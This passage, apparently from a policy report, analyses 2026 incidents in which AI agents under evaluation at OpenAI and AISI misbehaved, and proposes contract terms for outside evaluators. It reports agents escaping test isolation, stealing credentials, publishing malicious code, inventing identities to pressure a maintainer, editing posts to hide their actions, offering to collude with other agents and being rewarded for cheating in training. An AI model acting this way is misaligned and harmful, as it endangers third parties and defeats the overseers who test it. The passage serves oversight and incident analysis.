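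OpenAI now plans to write down which kinds of behaviour staff must report upwards, which teams must respond, and who may pause a test. A contract with a vendor might have contained such rules from the start, since a client can't assume that news will reach it informally. Employees were close enough to see the problem early, but OpenAI had not told them clearly what to do about it. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) lists both monitoring and governance among the gaps, and the governance gap seems to have done more harm.

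OpenAI also lacked a quick way to stop the tests, despite having full legal control over its computers. The alert came just after noon UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and took control of one of the machines running the store. On 23 July, OpenAI finished shutting down work with the family of models behind most of the attack. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. It is now building tools to halt every test of a given kind at once.

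Other causes would probably have been the same if a contractor had run the same model on the same tasks, with the same software store, Artifactory. The agents exploited flaws in Artifactory that even its maker did not know about, and OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The impossible tasks came with ExploitGym.

Some of the behaviour also came from training. When OpenAI reviewed the training records, it found that agents had received rewards after cheating or breaking into parts of their own test computers. The model behind the attack had trained during the weeks when agents were using the first message board, so rebuilding the store could not remove what the model had already learned. Only the developer could have corrected this, and a contractor testing a finished model could not have seen it.

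The novelty of the agents' behaviour is a weaker excuse for OpenAI's later failures than for its earlier ones. In early May, few people would have expected agents to use a software store as a message board, but by 27 June OpenAI's responders had watched them do it.

### AISI's tests of 25 to 28 July

AISI's employees ran its tests, but they were outsiders to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models they were testing. The case therefore shows both how a test can fail when the tester's own employees run it and how little a developer can see of a test run elsewhere.

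According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran seven models 122 times in total on a new cyber range and an older one to compare the two. Cyber ranges are simulated networks for an agent to attack. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had the developers' hacking filters switched off.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3 per cent). The numbers are too small for precise rates, and a single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one long effort.

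That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people, some of them harmful, and left notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task. Later agents found and reused what it had left behind, including an access token that GPT-5.6 Sol picked up.

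The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public was suspicious of it and opened it on an isolated system, where it could do no damage. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

### Detection, and when the developers heard

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code on GitHub, the site that hosts the open-source project. AISI stopped all related tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

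This was much faster than OpenAI's response on 19 July, probably in part because AISI employed both teams. The security staff didn't have to find a contact at another company, and the evaluators didn't need a client's permission to stop. However, the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so it could have gone on for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring, since AISI wasn't monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran.

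AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert. It is not clear when AISI told Anthropic, whose model was responsible for most of the actions. Irregular, a paid contractor, had warned OpenAI sooner, but it could pass on what Anthropic had already found, while AISI first had to review its own runs. Still, an early warning does not need to include a full explanation, and OpenAI could have used those six days to check how the same model behaved elsewhere.

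AISI had also decided on internet access and written the agents' instructions. In response, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, judges requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and arranges for testers to report incidents. The promise suggests that OpenAI had left much of this to its partners.

### Causes of the AISI incident

Few of the causes AISI identifies have much to do with who employed the testers. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI says this cannot be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in other runs even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Either an employee or a contractor could have made the mistake in the instructions, and either could have caught it by having a colleague attempt the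 task first.

According to OpenAI, AISI's instructions to the agents also did not say what they could do on the open internet, although they named the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. Pinsent Masons reports that AISI's technical report lists this omission among five possible contributing factors, along with the disabled filters. AISI says it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. Its staff could have added them in a sentence, so the omission came from an outdated assumption about the models, which an outside firm might well have shared.

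AISI had reason to doubt that assumption before the tests began. Four days earlier, on 21 July, it published a post reporting that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating on a test is very different from trying to deceive a stranger on GitHub, but it does show that a model will break rules. Like OpenAI, AISI already had the relevant knowledge in-house, but it admits that it did not reconsider the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

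AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and committed itself to three changes before restarting them. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, it had made all three:

- tighter controls on internet access;
- monitoring of evaluations while they run;
- a review of how it designs its evaluations and their environments.

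In its earlier account, AISI had said that staff would no longer have internet access by default and would have to justify it each time. It had also promised to check that an agent could solve each task in the intended way. The institute worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, another government body, and resumed most of its evaluations that week, though it says there is more to do. This is AISI's own assessment, but it said in August that it also intended to have METR review the incident independently and had not yet settled the scope.

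### Whether the two cases are comparable

OpenAI's agents defeated barriers that should have kept them off the internet, whereas AISI gave its agents internet access from the start and reports that none of them tried to break out of their test computers. OpenAI's case therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how well a sealed environment holds, and AISI's provides almost none. The damage was smaller in AISI's case, but that does not show that AISI was better at containing models.

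This difference matters less for the question of oversight, and it makes OpenAI's slow response look worse. AISI expected its agents to be online, so it had to tell permitted traffic from unauthorised traffic, which is harder than detecting any traffic from a sealed network. Yet OpenAI's agents were online for 11 days, from 8 to 19 July, before an alert led the company to stop the tests, compared with three days at most for AISI's.

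Differences between the two cases limit this comparison. OpenAI's environment was not completely sealed, since the software store fetched packages from outside and some other research tasks had controlled internet access. Traffic from the store may therefore have looked normal. AISI was lucky that its agent used Tor, which stands out more than an ordinary web connection. AISI also had only 122 runs to review. At ten minutes each, one person could skim that many transcripts in about 20 hours, while tens of thousands would take a large team weeks.

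The two failures shared several causes despite the different networks. In both, agents that seemed to have no legitimate solution looked for one outside the test, and nobody was reading their output in real time. Automatic monitoring of the agents' reasoning could have raised an alarm in either case, whether or not the network was sealed.

Unstated scope was a more important cause at AISI than at OpenAI, where Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Better instructions might still have helped. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them when it used the instructions and software from its public products. OpenAI changed both at once, so the experiments don't show how much of the improvement came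 from the instructions.

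## Terms for checking outside evaluators without steering them

The incidents at Irregular and AISI showed that a developer has good reason to check an outside evaluator's computer security before lending it an unreleased model. Even careful evaluators have security problems. In August 2026, METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which gave access to public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

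A good agreement would let the developer check the evaluator's machines but not choose the questions or edit the report, because control over either would make the report less useful to everyone else.

### Control over what evaluators publish

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers need outsiders to help find flaws in their models. It proposes standard forms for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and shared channels for warning every developer a flaw affects. Much of the benefit disappears if a developer can veto what an evaluator publishes.

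In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication because they feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, according to anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The fear is reasonable, but a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. If a model learned to cheat because of one unusual training method, readers would need to know about the method to judge the risk, but a competitor could then copy it.

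Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not apply to all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

A developer can influence a report even without a veto. When METR and Redwood Research visited OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack, they received a fuller set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but say they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that not wanting to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious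 incidents affected their decisions about drafting and redaction. This admission is strong evidence that depending on developers affects what outside investigators report, because the investigators had good reason to present their report as unaffected.

The problem in that case was access, not money. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for such work, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free usage. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it can afford to refuse fees. But only OpenAI can give it access to an unreleased OpenAI model. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

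Secrecy also makes a report harder to check. When reviewing an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) asked Anthropic to confirm in writing several assumptions that METR's assessment depended on, but could not publish the answers. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every conclusion that drew on private evidence, which at least shows readers where they have to trust METR.

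Developers can also influence evaluators by giving advice. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design the tests, though the company says it lets outside teams apply their own methods to early versions of its models. Evaluators can ignore the advice, and some of it may be good, but if they all follow one developer's advice, they may share that developer's blind spots.

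### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work at a developer, with access similar to an employee's. Because they use the developer's computers, the developer doesn't have to inspect anyone else's network. But it decides which files they can open and whom they can talk to, so it has more ways to steer them.

Amodei promised in September to bring in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. By mid-October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

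Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to make redactions, but they may dispute these publicly. METR is in the top tier, with employee-like access and similar publication rights.

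These terms do not seem to cover all of METR's work for Anthropic. Anthropic could still have vetoed METR's review of part of the company's August risk report, published five days after the announcement.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising them access to unreleased model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. The table compares terms at the two companies.

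| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological risks in the August report | Lowest tier | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models and data | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
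| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models and tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo's agreement usefully stops OpenAI from asking for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and it lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. So if an employee says that managers ignored a warning, Apollo's report might include only a sentence noting that it could not report a conversation.

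METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and choose its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reasonably compares this to contract work. He welcomes the agreements but argues they fall well short of employee-level access, since evaluators can't use OpenAI's internal Slack and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

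Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the evaluators' teams, and may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article's main objections concern published terms. A developer needs some say over who enters its offices, for example to keep out someone about to join a rival. But it may also reject its sharpest critics. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to give the evaluator a written reason for any rejection.

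Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, the dismissals will probably make some employees more cautious, and Balesni says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to speak. Reuters reports that developers have discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work, which would protect secrets but make candid interviews harder. METR has proposed private interviews instead.

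Outsiders with good access can find problems that a developer has missed. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March. Both exercises had a clear target and depended on access to internal systems, but they don't show how well an evaluator could investigate a decision that senior managers would prefer to keep private.

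### Contract terms for the test environment

Many evaluations will still run on an outside evaluator's computers. Six contract terms would help a developer inspect those evaluations and trace faults in them without deciding what the evaluator concludes.

One term is a signed description of the test environment. Before testing starts, the evaluator would state which software the machines run, which outside addresses they can reach, which targets the model may attack and which of its safeguards are off. The SC Media commentary on the summer's incidents also calls for a dated record of every run, showing the settings actually in force, whether other customers shared the system, and where the evaluator stored the evidence. The run record matters most when a promise that the network is isolated turns out to be wrong.

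The developer should also be able to check the network before the first run. Since changing its rules on 31 August, Anthropic has required its testing partners to verify their networks. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend testing safety controls with both people and AI systems before using those controls. According to National Law Review, the agencies want organisations to confirm, before restarting after an incident, that network restrictions, monitors and shutdown tools work. One suggested check is to replay the incident and see whether the new controls would have caught it.

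The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, gives similar advice in *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November. It recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools or network access, and issuing credentials that expire quickly. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

Shared transcripts let the developer look for problems that the network check missed. The American agencies recommend keeping time-stamped logs that an agent can't alter, and giving transcripts to the security teams of organisations that an incident affects. A contract would have to go further than this to give the developer transcripts of ordinary runs. Sharing those is risky for the evaluator, because they reveal its test questions and the developer could train its next model on them. The contract could limit access to the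 developer's security staff and forbid training on the transcripts.

Stop conditions set out what will halt a test and who can halt it. The American agencies recommend automatically shutting down an agent that misbehaves and pausing similar ones, and the Australian agency recommends rehearsing an emergency shutdown. OpenAI's responders were slow to stop their own tests in July, so the rehearsal is worthwhile. However, a developer that can halt a test for any reason can halt one that is going badly for it. Linking each stop to an event on the network, such as an unexpected outside connection, would reduce this risk. The evaluator should also be free to publish the time and reason for every stop.

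A reporting deadline limits how long one company can take to tell the other about an incident. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI about its agents' behaviour, and a 24-hour deadline for a first warning would have cut that to one day. At a NIST workshop in May, participants called for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' duties, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

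A deadline that starts when someone discovers a problem doesn't speed up the discovery. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga notes that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and says OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents broke into a government site. Monitoring would have helped with the false tip, but a deadline would help only with whatever part of the 84 days came after OpenAI knew about the break-in.

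The last term, which the SC Media commentator calls a retrospective right, would require an evaluator that finds a serious fault in its systems, even during another customer's test, to tell every customer whose runs used the faulty part. A customer could also ask the evaluator to check the customer's own past runs for the fault. Evaluators could do this without naming other customers, provided they had kept the run records. Irregular warned other developers within days, but those developers had to rely on its goodwill or on unpublished contract terms. A smaller customer with less influence over its evaluator might get no warning.

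### What is binding and what is voluntary

Most of these terms have no legal force unless a contract includes them. The American practices are voluntary, though lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become the benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. If they are right, a court might ask why an evaluator had no list of permitted connections. The agencies point out that existing laws on reporting cyber incidents still apply.

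The Australian testing guidance is also advisory, but Australia plans to legislate. On 10 November its government announced that companies offering the most advanced models there would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. A regulator would enforce the rules, with "significant penalties" for breaches. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government has not published a draft law, a start date or a definition of the companies covered. The announcement followed the break-in at the Australian government site, and the government called OpenAI's disclosure of the incident inadequate.

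The developers' own commitments vary in force. Anthropic can enforce its August rules by refusing to lend a model to a partner that doesn't follow them, but nobody outside Anthropic can enforce them against Anthropic. OpenAI promised on 4 August to review outside testing, including isolation, credential handling, monitoring and stop conditions. The review covers many of the same topics as Anthropic's rules, but the promise doesn't oblige OpenAI to adopt any terms. The White House accord that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed in September supports independent assessment, but it doesn't specify how evaluators should work and isn't legally enforceable.

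Embedded evaluation, which Tom's Guide describes as voluntary oversight, has the same weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are unsettled. A contract can protect an evaluator during an assessment, but the developer can still decline to sign another.

### The terms applied to a three-day test

In a hypothetical case, a developer hires a security firm to test a new model from 9 a.m. on Monday to 9 a.m. on Thursday. The firm plans 3,000 runs and tells the developer that the machines are offline. But an engineer has left an internet connection open by mistake, and the model first uses it at 3 p.m. on Monday. The table shows what each term would do on its own.

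| Term | Would it reveal the open connection? | When |
|---|---|---|
| Signed description | No, because the firm believes the machines are offline | – |
| Network check | Yes, if it covers the affected machines and the open route | Monday, before 9 a.m. |
| Automatic stop on outside traffic | Yes, if a monitored gateway carries the traffic | Monday, about 3 p.m. |
| Transcripts delivered each morning | Yes, if someone searches them for public addresses | Tuesday |
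| Transcripts delivered at the end | Yes, on the same condition | Thursday or later |
| 24-hour reporting deadline | No, but the developer hears sooner once the firm knows | Within a day of the firm's discovery |
| Retrospective right | Only if someone finds the fault in another test | Possibly months later |

If the engineer had opened the connection deliberately, thinking the developer wanted a realistic test, the firm would have listed internet access in the signed description, and the developer could have objected before Monday. It is unclear which kind of mistake left Irregular's tests online, so a signed description might not have prevented those incidents.

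The network check is the easiest way to catch an accident, but it has to be thorough. If one machine in ten has the fault, checking a single random machine will miss it 90 per cent of the time, and checking 20 will miss it about 12 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>20</sup>). A script can test every machine in minutes. It should try to reach more than ordinary websites, because a network might block those and still allow connections to a public software registry, where Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package. The script could also look up each invented company name on the public internet, in case a real company uses it.

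A check on Monday can't catch a setting that someone changes on Tuesday, so the firm also needs the automatic stop. A gateway could alert both companies at once, showing the developer which outside addresses a model had tried to reach without revealing the test questions or scores. If the firm had intentionally given the model internet access, as AISI did, it would need a list of permitted sites and a stop for anything else.

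Stopping on Monday afternoon would use up part of a tight schedule, and a firm that expects to miss its deadline has a reason to dismiss the alert as a false alarm. The contract should therefore extend the deadline automatically after a safety stop.

If the firm had no gateway, the developer could still search the transcripts of Monday's 1,000 or so runs on Tuesday morning. Anthropic's broad scan for signs of internet access flagged about 2 per cent of transcripts. At that rate the developer would have about 20 to read, which would take a little over three hours at ten minutes each. A hacking test might produce more flags, because the models write about networks constantly. The developer could probably still find the connection on Tuesday, but the model would have had most of a day to misuse it.

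Suppose instead that nobody checks the network or reads the transcripts, and the firm discovers the fault six months later while testing a rival's model. The retrospective right would require the firm to tell the developer which of the 3,000 runs used the faulty machines. The developer could then search its own copies of the transcripts for real addresses and warn anyone the model had attacked. Without run records, the firm would have to work out from old logs which machines had been online, if it still had them.
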